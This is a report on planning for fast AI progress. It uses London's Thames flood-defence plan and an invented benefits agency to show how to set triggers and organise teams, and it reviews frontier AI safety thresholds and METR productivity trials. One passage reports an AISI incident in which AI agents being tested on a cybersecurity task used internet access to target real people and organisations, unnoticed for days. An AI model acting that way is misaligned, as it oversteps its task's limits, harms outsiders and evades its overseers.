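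1. Decide what the plan has to achieve and find the conditions under which it would stop achieving it. A dike might keep a town dry until the sea has risen by one metre, whatever year that happens.
2. Use forecasts to estimate when those conditions could arrive. A new forecast changes the dates but not the conditions.
3. List the actions that could come next, and the conditions under which each of them would fail in turn.
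4. Map the possible sequences. The result looks like a metro map on which passengers can change lines at certain stations but never travel back, and it shows which early choices rule out later ones.
5. Choose the first actions, along with anything needed to keep the later ones possible.
6. Pick signposts and triggers, and prepare the response to each trigger.

For the last step, Walker advises doing the studies, the design work and the political and financial planning beforehand, and keeping the results until they are needed.

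The benefits agency could use this method for its most complex cases, such as suspected overpayments going back several years. Each case takes an experienced caseworker about 40 hours, and the team can finish 100 a month. (The agency's figures in this section are invented.) The current arrangement fails once more than 100 cases arrive each month, whether that happens in 2027 or 2035.

The agency could then train more caseworkers, which takes two years, or use AI to assemble the evidence, which might raise the limit to 150 cases. Once AI can handle a 40-hour case, the agency could give it whole cases and have caseworkers check the results. If the agency cut the team early to save money, nobody would be left to check them.

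### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood defences are the best-known real case. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, has been in use since 1982. It closes to keep storm tides and unusually high tides out of the city, while walls upstream hold back ordinary high tides. The walls downstream have to be higher because the barrier doesn't protect them.

The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, published a plan in 2012 for protecting the estuary until the end of the century. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists the plan's thresholds. The work tied to each threshold has to be finished before the estuary reaches it.

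| Threshold | Work to finish first | Deadline set in 2012 | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm tide with a 0.1% chance in any year would exceed 5.24 metres at Southend, near the sea | Raise the downstream walls by 30 to 60 cm | 2040 | 2040 |
| The barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Raise some upstream walls by about 50 cm | 2065 | 2050 |
| A storm tide with a 0.1% chance in any year would exceed 6.5 metres at the barrier | Improve or replace the barrier and raise the downstream walls again | 2070 | 2070 |

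The limit of 50 closures exists because crews can't do the maintenance the gates need while closing them every few days. Raising the upstream walls lets the Environment Agency leave the gates open during higher tides.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes a check every five years and a full revision every ten. Staff track ten kinds of change, including sea level, the condition of the walls and public attitudes to flooding. If projections change, they move the deadlines but keep the required heights. In the first full revision, they brought the upstream deadline forward by 15 years, after the monitoring review adopted a higher sea level projection and a higher starting level for ordinary high tides.

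The number of closures is a poor warning sign, even though the threshold for action is defined by it. The Thames Barrier closed 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014, but in most years it has closed five times or fewer, so a planner who treated that one bad winter as a trigger would have raised the walls decades early. In 2021 the Environment Agency found no statistically significant increase in closures since the barrier opened, so a planner who waited for a clear trend might have started too late. The agency instead predicts closures from the average height of the highest regular tides, which varies much less with the weather.

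The first revision also corrected mistakes about lead times. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* raised the planning time for the downstream work from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Planning for a 2040 deadline therefore has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035, even before allowing for construction. The deadline for choosing what to do about the barrier moved from 2050 to 2040 for a similar reason, so both jobs became more urgent even without a faster rise in sea level.

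Keeping several options open until 2040 takes work too. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven possible designs, and the planners need rights to the land for all of them until they choose one.

The plan may still be too late. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the barrier would need replacing between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20 billion, according to the IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted*. Officials had told ministers that the gates were closing more often than expected, according to Greenwich Wire's (2026) summary of the report. The plan allows 30 years between choosing a design and having it in operation. If that is right, a barrier needed in 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one needed in 2050 required a decision in 2020. Engineers could probably work faster in an emergency,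 but they would be making up for a missed signal, even though other countries study the plan as a model.

### How early a trigger has to fire

Suppose AI reaches the agency's trigger the day after the agency has run its test. Nobody will notice until the next test. Managers then need time to decide what to do, and staff need time to do it. To be ready even in this unlucky case, the agency needs a warning as long as all three periods together:

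warning needed = checking interval + decision time + lead time

The agency tests AI on complex cases every three months, takes one month to decide and needs nine months to put a system into use, which makes 13 months. It therefore has to estimate what AI will be able to do 13 months before it can handle a 40-hour case. If the length of case that AI can handle doubles every *d* months, the answer is:

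trigger = 40 hours ÷ 2^(13/*d*)

If the doubling time is four months, there are 3.25 doublings in 13 months and the trigger belongs at about 4.2 hours, compared with about 11 hours if the doubling time is seven months. METR has found both rates on software tasks in different periods, and AI may improve at casework at a different rate. After running a few tests, the agency can use its own estimate of the doubling time.

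Meanwhile, the agency has to choose between the two triggers. If it acts at 4.2 hours and the slower pace holds, AI will need almost 23 months to reach 40 hours, so the agency will be ready about 10 months early. If it waits until 11 hours and the faster pace holds, AI will be able to handle the cases in about seven and a half months, and the agency could be more than five months late.

Suppose an idle system costs $300,000 a month and each month of delay loses $1 million in savings. Being 10 months early then costs about $3 million, and being late costs about $5.6 million. On these figures, the agency should choose the lower trigger if it thinks the chance of the faster pace is more than about one in three.

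Checking more often also helps. Monthly tests cut the warning needed to 11 months, which raises the faster-pace trigger from 4.2 hours to about 5.9 hours.

However, testing more often produces more false alarms. If each test has a 10% chance of wrongly showing that AI has reached the trigger, the agency has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm a year with quarterly tests and a 72% chance with monthly ones. It can reduce this risk by waiting for two positive results in a row, but then it has to allow for a delay of one more testing interval.

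| Testing rule | Warning needed | Trigger if AI doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 7 months | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, one result | 13 months | 4.2 hours | 11 hours | 34% |
| Monthly, one result | 11 months | 5.9 hours | 13.5 hours | 72% |
| Monthly, two results in a row | 12 months | 5 hours | 12.2 hours | 10% |

Monthly tests with confirmation need less warning than single quarterly tests and give far fewer false alarms. This works only if the errors are independent, so the agency should use fresh cases each month, because a flawed test can give the same wrong result when repeated.

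The agency can further limit the damage from a false alarm by splitting its response. Suppose five of the nine months are cheap preparation, such as connecting records and drafting the contract, and the other four are expensive installation. With quarterly tests and the faster pace, the trigger for preparation is still AI handling 4.2-hour cases. But installation needs only eight months' warning (three to notice, one to decide and four to install), so its trigger can be AI handling 10-hour cases. If progress turns out to be slow, the expensive part will be ready six months early instead of 10.

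The less time an agency needs to respond, the less its forecast matters. If the trigger assumes the faster pace and the slower one holds, the agency will act three weeks early for every month of warning it needs. It would gain more from getting its legal authority and budget approved in advance than from a better estimate of the doubling time.

### Which signposts to watch

A good warning sign changes early enough to leave time for a response, doesn't fluctuate so much that people stop believing it, and is relevant to the decision. No single measure of AI does well on all three criteria.

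| Signpost | Main advantage | Main weakness | What the agency could use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tests on its own cases | Measures the work that matters | Takes staff time, and covers only AI the agency can get | Starting preparation and installation |
| Published time horizons | Years of data, at no cost | Mostly software tasks | Estimating the doubling time |
| Cost per finished case | Easy to measure | Means little until AI can do the work | Deciding when to buy |
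| Share of AI research done by AI | May change before everything else | Companies hold most of the evidence | Revising the triggers themselves |

Private tests should set off the main actions because they are closest to the decision. If the agency used METR's software figure instead, it would already be preparing, because that figure was about three hours in May 2026 and at either pace would have passed 4.2 hours by early autumn. On the agency's own cases, AI can so far handle only about two hours' work. At the faster pace, that still leaves only about four months before preparation has to begin.

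An early trigger is also easier to measure. METR has warned that its older tests were unreliable above 16 hours, so a planner waiting for AI to manage 40-hour tasks might not have been able to tell when it did. A trigger at 4 or 5 hours is well within the range tests can cover.

AI can be too expensive to buy even when it passes every test. At $50 an hour, a 40-hour case costs the agency $2,000 in staff time. If AI costs $3,000 per case and a caseworker needs five hours to check the result, the agency spends $1,250 more on each case. Switching saves money only when the price of AI falls below $1,750. If the price halves every six months, that takes less than five months, so price alone is a weak reason to delay preparation. The agency should record the whole cost of each finished case, because a newer model with a lower list price may use more computing per case.

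The share of AI research done by AI is less directly related to casework than the other warning signs, but it affects how much time each of them gives the agency. Sarma and colleagues say the indicator most relevant to sudden gains is how much AI is speeding up AI research. They suggest that if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, planners should revise any scenario that assumes a long wait. The agency would respond to such news by recalculating its trigger with a shorter doubling time, rather than buying anything. With a doubling every three months, the trigger would drop from 4.2 hours to about two. AI has already reached that level in the example, so preparation would start at once.

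Different decisions also need different warning signs. The number of forged documents that staff catch is a bad one, since it may stay low because the forgeries have become good. Staff could instead try each month to make a convincing payslip with tools that anyone can download. One success would be enough to start checking payslips with employers, because a false alarm would do little harm.

### Capability thresholds at AI companies

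The leading AI companies have adopted triggers for their own models. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" risk categories and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. All three work in broadly the same way. The company tests whether a model could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it could, the company has to add stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model and filters on what it will answer. The policies specify who decides and what evidence they must record.

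Google DeepMind's version includes a form of the timing rule. Its researchers set an alert threshold below each critical level, to leave a margin for capabilities a model might gain before the next tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a revised version might within months, and began preparing its response.

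Other companies have acted before they were sure a model was dangerous, accepting a possible false alarm so that they wouldn't miss a real warning sign. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology without definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

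Some thresholds have become harder to test as models approach them. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored so high on Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability that the tests could no longer show it was below the next threshold. Anthropic instead relied largely on asking its staff whether the model could replace a junior researcher. That may have been the best evidence available, but people who build a product and want to release it are not ideal judges of whether it has reached a threshold.

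Companies have also loosened their commitments about what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. Mengesha describes firm commitments to halt work or hold back a model if the required safeguards are missing. But Anthropic's policy also allowed it to lower its requirements if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, and OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

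That argument is reasonable, and it would have been just as reasonable in 2023, when Anthropic first made the promise. The thresholds have led companies to add safeguards they could manage while still releasing their models. Stopping would have been a much bigger sacrifice, and the promise to stop was dropped before anyone could see whether it would be kept.

Mengesha gives several reasons why companies resist fixed triggers. Triggers limit what managers can do under competitive pressure, and vagueness helps a company bargain with regulators. Triggers are also expensive to maintain, and without steady funding a monitoring system turns into an occasional meeting that gives no early warning. False alarms damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, and missed signals let harm build up unnoticed.

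Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would say in advance what they would do in particular scenarios. Those that failed to act when the conditions they had set were met could lose a financial bond. Nobody has tried this with AI. In experiments where groups have to pay to avoid a shared disaster, cooperation tends to collapse when the players don't know exactly where the danger begins. This suggests that companies acting alone will do too little.

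### Should triggers be automatic?

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating signposts as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams, reached the top of benchmarks that were meant to stay difficult for years, and spread rapidly among consumers. No single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly because people can't specify a meaningful threshold far in advance, they argue about how much a threshold matters once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances they couldn't foresee.

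A government that had promised in 2015 to overhaul legal services once AI passed a bar exam would have acted in 2023, even though passing the exam was weak evidence that AI could do a lawyer's job.

But the same history also supports automatic triggers. Hardly anyone had decided in advance what to do when AI passed those milestones, so it is unsurprising that they did nothing. Without a prior commitment, people can dismiss each result by saying the test was too easy, and those who would have to change their plans are often the ones who decide whether it was. Anthropic and OpenAI did act on biological risks, having written down beforehand what they would do.

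Sarma and colleagues don't oppose triggers altogether, since they recommend explicit ones for reassessing a plan. One of their examples is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without supervision. A planner can build on this by matching how automatic the response is to how hard it would be to undo:

- A cheap or reversible step starts as soon as the signpost reaches the trigger, using money that managers have already approved.
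- An expensive step starts with a meeting on a fixed date, where named people have to decide whether to go ahead and record why.
- A step that would be very hard to reverse, such as ending the training of caseworkers, should need evidence of several kinds and never follow from one number.

The default matters as much as the threshold. If preparation needs the director's signature, the one month that the agency allowed for deciding can easily become four. At the faster pace, the length of case that AI can handle will grow by about two-thirds in those three extra months. A busy director won't cause this delay if preparation goes ahead unless the director stops it in writing.

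Managers should be free to change a trigger when they learn that it measures the wrong thing, but they should do so at a scheduled review, before AI gets close to meeting it. Changing a trigger in the week that AI meets it looks like an excuse, even when the reasons are good.

### When AI improves faster than anyone can check

Adaptive plans depend on people being able to respond faster than conditions change. That was a fair assumption about the sea, even if London's planners may have missed a date, but it could be wrong for AI. If the length of case that AI can handle doubled every two months, the agency's 13-month warning would have to begin when AI could handle a 27-minute case. That is so far below 40 hours that the agency could infer almost nothing about whether AI will ever handle its complex cases, and so could not justify spending much money.

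More frequent monitoring can help for a while. Sarma and colleagues say that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time, more like financial trading than ordinary technology forecasting, and looking for sudden jumps as well as trends. They accept that on the shortest timelines, events could overtake much of the preparation they propose.

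Responding faster helps more than testing more often. If the agency tested monthly, had approval in advance and needed only four months for installation, it would need five months' warning instead of 13. Even with a two-month doubling time, its trigger would then be about seven hours, which is high enough to be a useful warning sign. The agency would have to finish the slow work, such as getting approval, before any trigger fired, just as London's planners have to secure land for barriers they may never build.

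However fast AI improves, the agency also controls how fast it adopts it. It can bar new systems from deciding complex cases until staff have tested them on closed ones, however impressive they look. This protects applicants from a hasty purchase, but it doesn't stop applicants or criminals from using the same AI immediately.

The agency needs protections that work without a warning. It could hold unusually large payments until someone has confirmed the documents with their source, and let a duty manager extend that rule to all new claims for two weeks. Honest applicants would wait longer for their money, so the extension should end automatically unless senior managers renew it.

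## Setting up teams that can change course

The agency can choose good triggers and still respond too slowly if nobody has the authority, staff or money to act on them. Its managers have to decide who may start and stop a trial, where the AI specialists work, how often money can be reallocated, and how offices share what they learn.

### Who may start and stop a trial

When approval is slow, some people use AI without it. In IMD's *When AI evolves quarterly, but your organization plans annually* (2026), the strategy professor Michael Yaziji describes a Fortune 500 company whose marketing department had used ChatGPT for six months despite a company-wide ban. The department had asked for approval in January, and IT had promised a reply in the third quarter. The procurement team waited three months for permission to use a contract analysis tool, and by the time it was installed, two newer versions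 had come out.

Yaziji doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the story. Still, a ban could plausibly leave an organisation with all the risks of a trial and nobody monitoring it.

The agency could base permission to test AI on who might be harmed. A team that tests AI on closed cases inside the agency's own systems can't affect anybody's benefits, so the team's leader could start the same day. A trial on live claims should need approval from somebody outside the team.

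Stopping a trial should be easier than starting one. The person who can stop it shouldn't be the person running it, whose career may depend on its success. Whoever has the power to stop trials may use it too often, because people will blame them for letting a harmful trial continue but not for ending a useful one. Reviewing every stop within a few days would help.

A rule can also end trials without anyone having to argue for ending them. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, gives new features to the company's own employees first and releases only those they keep using, according to notes by the programmer Simon Willison. This test alone would be weak for the agency, because caseworkers might keep using a tool that saves them time but makes more mistakes.

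### Where the AI specialists work

| Arrangement | Main advantage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Central AI group | Scarce experts work together and set one standard | Requests pile up, and the experts don't know the local work |
| Independent local teams | People who know the work can act at once | Teams buy similar tools, build incompatible systems and don't share lessons |
| Local teams with shared tools, data rules and security | Teams choose how to use AI without rebuilding the basics | The shared group can become a bottleneck, and a flaw in a shared tool affects everyone |

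Yaziji prefers the third arrangement, in which departments choose their own tools and mix of people and AI, while the centre sets firm rules on ethics, security and financial controls and makes sure that data can move between systems. A central group would have to keep up with AI in marketing, law and finance at once, each with different suppliers and risks. If every team goes its own way, the company may pay for five tools that do much the same thing. Yaziji argues from general principles and gives no data on how companies with each arrangement have done.

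Some practical evidence supports sharing the basics. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, runs its tests on a common platform. The platform gives researchers a safe place to run untrusted code and a single connection to AI suppliers, through which the organisation can audit use and control spending. AISI says teams attempting serious tests usually build all this from scratch. Apollo Research, a safety lab, dropped its own testing framework after a three-month trial of AISI's, which had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. AISI is promoting its own tools here, but Apollo did give up a working system for them.

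The agency has to give its offices less freedom than most companies do, because two applicants in the same circumstances should get the same decision whichever office handles their claims. Its offices could use different tools to search files as long as they apply the same standards. If the agency has only two or three people who understand AI, it should probably keep them together at first, since a lone specialist has nobody to check their work.

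### How often to move money

If a team discovers halfway between budget rounds that it needs money, it has to wait six months when rounds are annual and about six weeks when they are quarterly. If the length of the cases that AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual rounds and by about 68% between quarterly ones.

But frequent rounds use up staff time. If a team spends a week preparing for each one, quarterly rounds take about 8% of its year and monthly rounds take 23%. It is also hard to recruit good people to a team that could lose all its money in three months.

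One solution is to guarantee most of a team's budget and regularly reallocate the rest. The reallocated part has to be large enough for successful trials to grow.

Yaziji suggests giving managers a budget instead of a fixed number of posts, and rewarding them for results however few people they employ. This makes sense, since a manager whose status depends on having a large staff has little reason to find out whether AI can do the work. But an office manager with complete freedom over the budget could save money by training nobody, and the agency would notice the shortage of trained staff only years later, so it should protect its training budget.

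### How lessons reach other teams

Six offices could each run the same failed trial if they can't share results. AISI's Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI models and their safeguards, has three sub-teams that share methods, tools and findings. A job advertisement, AISI's *Head of Strategy and Delivery*, describes staff who work alongside the researchers, clear obstacles and help get results to the officials who need them. Sharing is therefore part of somebody's job and doesn't depend on researchers having spare time.

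AI can help people find what colleagues have already done. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* reports that the Claude Code team now tells engineers who need background on some code to ask Claude instead of the person who wrote it. This works partly because Claude can read the code. A failed trial at the agency leaves much less to read unless somebody writes down what the team tried and why it stopped.

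### Separating experiments from daily operations

Management researchers call an organisation "ambidextrous" if it can run its existing business well while developing something new. The two kinds of work need different habits. A claims office tries to avoid mistakes and clear its queue, while a trial team has to try things that may fail. If the same manager runs both, that manager will probably move the trial's staff to claims whenever the queue grows.

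The best-known solution comes from *The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004), which studied 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation in 15 business units. The most successful companies gave the new work to a separate unit with its own processes and culture, but kept close links between the units at senior level. More than 90% of the attempts organized this way succeeded, compared with only a quarter of those run by existing departments and none of those run by cross-functional teams or by independent teams without management support.

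A separate team can fail if it isn't linked to the rest of the organization at the senior level. In the 1990s *USA Today* gave its online news service its own staff and a lot of independence, but the print side saw it as a rival and gave it little help. The publisher later kept the unit separate but brought its head into the senior team, held joint editorial meetings and tied executives' bonuses to shared goals.

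The 90% figure comes from only 15 attempts. Companies that believed strongly in an innovation may have given it both its own unit and more money, so the structure may not explain all of the success.

Other researchers doubt that separate units are necessary. In *Organizational Ambidexterity*, Hill contrasts them with the "contextual" approach that Gibson and Birkinshaw proposed in 2004, in which people divide their own time between current and new work. Managers support this by setting demanding goals and giving staff enough trust and help to meet them. Organisational ecologists are more pessimistic. O'Reilly and Tushman (2008) explain in *Ambidexterity as a dynamic capability* that the ecologists' evidence suggests most organisations are largely inert and eventually fail. When a company fails, a better one can replace it, but a benefits agency has no rival that could take over its applicants'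 claims.

Tarba, Jansen and colleagues review later research in *A microfoundational perspective of organizational ambidexterity* and find that the evidence largely confirms the benefits of ambidexterity. That supports doing both kinds of work but doesn't settle whether they need separate units. At the agency, a caseworker could try a letter-drafting tool between ordinary cases, but redesigning the whole appeals process probably needs people who don't also have a queue of cases to handle.

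### Anthropic's Claude Code team

Anthropic has adopted something close to O'Reilly and Tushman's structure. In January 2026 it announced in *Introducing Labs* that it was expanding a team for experimental products, alongside a Product organisation that turns the successful ones into products customers can rely on. Mike Krieger, the chief product officer, moved to Labs to build products.

The company has around 30 to 40 product managers in several specialised teams. Written principles about who the main users are let people make many decisions without asking for approval. People still review critical changes to Claude Code, but the team increasingly leaves less important parts to automated review.

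The Claude Code team once wrote a six-month roadmap that was out of date by the third month. It now plans shortly before it builds, holds few product reviews and tests prototypes with employees. In *Product development in the agentic era*, Yan, an Anthropic product manager, describes building a working prototype in an afternoon and finding problems that weeks of reviewing documents would have missed.

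Anthropic's product team also prepares for models that don't exist yet. In *How Anthropic's product team moves faster than anyone else* (Lenny's Newsletter), its head of product, Cat Wu, recommends building products that don't fully work yet, so that they are ready when a better model makes them work. New models also change how the team works. Willison notes that putting examples in a model's standing instructions is no longer best practice for recent models such as Fable 5.

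Most of this is Anthropic's description of itself and of tools it sells. There is more outside evidence about what went wrong. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three separate changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected different users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms.

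One change was supposed to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. Another change limited Claude to 25 words between actions and made its code measurably worse. The team reversed the word limit after four days, but a technology executive quoted by LeadDev pointed out that Anthropic's explanation came about seven weeks after the first of the three changes. Some customers had cancelled by then, and Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

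Making many changes quickly probably made the cause harder to find. According to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, Anthropic puts speed ahead of quality, although the company fixed a website bug three days after the newsletter's author complained about it. A software company can often repair its mistakes that way, but a benefits agency can't, because an applicant it wrongly refuses may miss the rent before anyone notices.

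### The UK's AI Security Institute

AISI shows how a government body can react quickly without reorganising each time. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and long-term funding commitments. According to *Workstream Lead*, another of its job advertisements, the head of each research team sets the team's direction, oversees its work and reports to a deputy director.

The institute also narrowed its remit and changed its name in 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). It was also ready when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. AISI released its findings six days later, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a reprinted New York Times report.

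More capable models also made one of AISI's old decisions unsafe. In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing on a cybersecurity task used their internet access to target real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says staff had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, but had not reconsidered the decision quickly enough as models improved.

The agents' activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, through general security monitoring that wasn't designed to watch the tests, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. They had the authority to stop the tests, but didn't know they needed to until that alert.

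AISI found no real-world harm from the incident. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and two months later it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. By then it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. This is AISI's own account, although it planned to have METR review the incident independently.

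AISI also depends on companies it can't compel to cooperate. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI might not get to test the two companies' new models. Hiring is also difficult because most staff can earn no more than £145,000 a year. Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies.

### An ordinary large employer

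The Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a more ordinary employer, though less is public about how it organised its AI work. In 2025 the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted its assessment had been inadequate.

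The bank's dispute over jobs suggests that early results from a new tool are a poor basis for permanent staff cuts. The agency could let trial teams change tools within days but decide on permanent jobs through a slower process that includes the union. Because the dispute was about jobs, it is little evidence of how the bank's planning cycle worked or who could stop a trial.

### What constant change does to staff

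Frequent reorganisation can harm people's health. Michael Dahl (2011), in *Organizational Change and Employee Stress*, studied prescriptions for 92,860 employees of large Danish organisations. Employees were more likely to receive stress-related medication if their organisation had changed, especially if it had changed in several ways at once. The link may not be causal, because struggling organisations may both reorganise more and be more stressful to work in. Still, the finding is a good reason not to change a caseworker's software, team and duties in the same month.

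Yaziji recommends letting each department reorganise at its own pace. He also recommends having people keep doing some work that AI could do more cheaply, so that they don't lose their skills. The agency will need those skills whenever a trial stops or an applicant appeals.

### Duties that stay fixed

Some responsibilities, including safety review, control over applicants' records and accountability for each decision, should stay the same however often the tools change. If a trial team holds these responsibilities, they may lapse when the team is disbanded.

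Outsiders can do part of the safety review. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems. Such access lets reviewers look for problems that a company hasn't thought to mention, although they still depend on its cooperation.

Even when a team's duty stays fixed, its rules may need to change. AISI was always responsible for containing its tests, but it kept using a rule that suited weaker models. The agency can avoid this by making each permission apply only to a named model. When a team switches to a new model, it loses the permission until a reviewer renews it.

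### How the agency could organise its teams

In this invented example, the agency has six offices with 100 caseworkers each. Every office gets a five-person trial team, made up of a leader, three experienced caseworkers and an AI specialist. The teams take 18 of the 600 caseworkers, or 3%, away from ordinary cases. A small central group hires the specialists and runs the shared tools, data rules and security.

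| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Start a trial on closed cases | Trial team's leader | Same day |
| Start a trial on live claims | Office manager and a central safety reviewer | Within 10 working days |
| Pause a trial | Anyone working on it | Immediately |
| Stop any trial | Head of quality, or a named deputy | Immediately, with a review within 5 working days |
| Restart a stopped trial | Director, with written advice from the head of quality | After the review |
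| Move trial money | Finance office and office managers | Every quarter |
| Cut permanent jobs | Director, after consulting the union | At the annual staffing review |

The head of quality doesn't run trials or gain from their success. The head of quality and the deputy can each stop a trial by cutting off the AI system's access to the agency's records, without waiting for the supplier.

The trial budget is $600,000 a quarter. Each team is guaranteed $75,000 a quarter for a full year, which uses $450,000 of the budget, and the teams compete for the other $150,000. Funding for a trial from that $150,000 ends after three months unless the team makes a case for renewing it. Before applying for more, a team must send the other offices a one-page account of its last trial, including what failed.

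Office managers will be tempted to use their trial teams to clear backlogs. They may do so in an emergency, but they have to report it at the next budget round, where other offices can ask for the money the team didn't use.

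## Running fast experiments as models change

A trial that wins extra money from the agency has three months to show that it deserves more. The AI may change during those months, so a trial team needs short tests that it can repeat cheaply on the next model. (The agency's figures in this section are invented.)

### From an assumption to a decision

One team wants AI to help with claims from self-employed people, which take a caseworker 10 hours on average. The AI would read the bank statements and invoices and write a summary of the applicant's income. The team could test the idea like this:

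1. State the assumption and the result that would change the decision. The team assumes that AI finds every source of income in a file, and agrees to drop the idea for now if it misses any in more than two files out of 20.
2. Choose the cheapest test that could produce that result. Here, 20 closed files and one afternoon are enough.
3. Run the test without changing the rule halfway through.
4. Decide within a week.
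5. Record the files, the instructions, the exact model and the result, so that somebody else can run the same test on the next model.

The first step can save the most time. If the managers would carry on whatever the result, the team doesn't need the test.

Small tests are more useful for rejecting ideas than for approving them. If AI misses income in eight of the 20 files, the team has learned enough to stop. But if it gets all 20 right, it could still be failing on up to about 14% of files, so the team needs a bigger test before anyone relies on the AI.

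### Why impressions are not enough

Giving caseworkers the tool and asking whether it saves them time would be even easier, but programmers who answered that question in the METR trial mentioned earlier got it badly wrong.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real jobs on software projects they knew well. They estimated how long each job would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

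Jobs took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The programmers recorded the time for each job themselves, so their overall impression contradicted their own records.

The 19% slowdown applies to one group of programmers using tools from early 2025. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, the projects had strict standards, and fewer than half the programmers had used Cursor before. The 95% confidence interval was also wide, from a 2% to a 39% slowdown.

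METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 jobs. Ten people from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less, but both results were also consistent with a slowdown of up to 9%. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, mainly because of the refusals to work without AI mentioned earlier. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed also kept some jobs out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any job that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

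Programmers may be better at judging where AI helps than how much it helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and estimates a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help substantially.

Estimates of AI's benefits also depend on what people are asked to estimate. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Part of that gap could be real, because people use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as building a dashboard their project doesn't much need. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

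METR's latest design compares two AI models, so nobody has to give up AI. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same piece of code run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, and it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. But the agency could use the same design once its caseworkers refuse to go back to working by hand.

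### Timing the agency's claims

Suppose the AI does well on the closed files, and the central safety reviewer lets the teams try it on live claims. Caseworkers still check the original documents and make every decision. The teams are now testing whether the summaries save time.

As each claim arrives, a caseworker estimates how long it will take. A computer then randomly assigns the claim to be done with or without the AI tool, because caseworkers might save the tool for easy claims if they chose. Caseworkers record all the time they spend, including time spent correcting the AI's mistakes. A claim stays in its group even if the caseworker gives up on the tool, because that will happen in ordinary use too.

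The number of claims needed depends on how much their length varies and how small a saving the agency wants to detect:

claims per group ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ saving)²

The standard deviation, here 5 hours, measures how far claims typically fall from the average. Using 15.7 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real saving of the chosen size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

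The agency's 18 trial caseworkers can each spend about 30 hours a week on these claims.

| Saving the trial should detect | Claims per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 44 | About a week and a half |
| 1.5 hours | 175 | 6 weeks |
| 45 minutes | 700 | 25 weeks |

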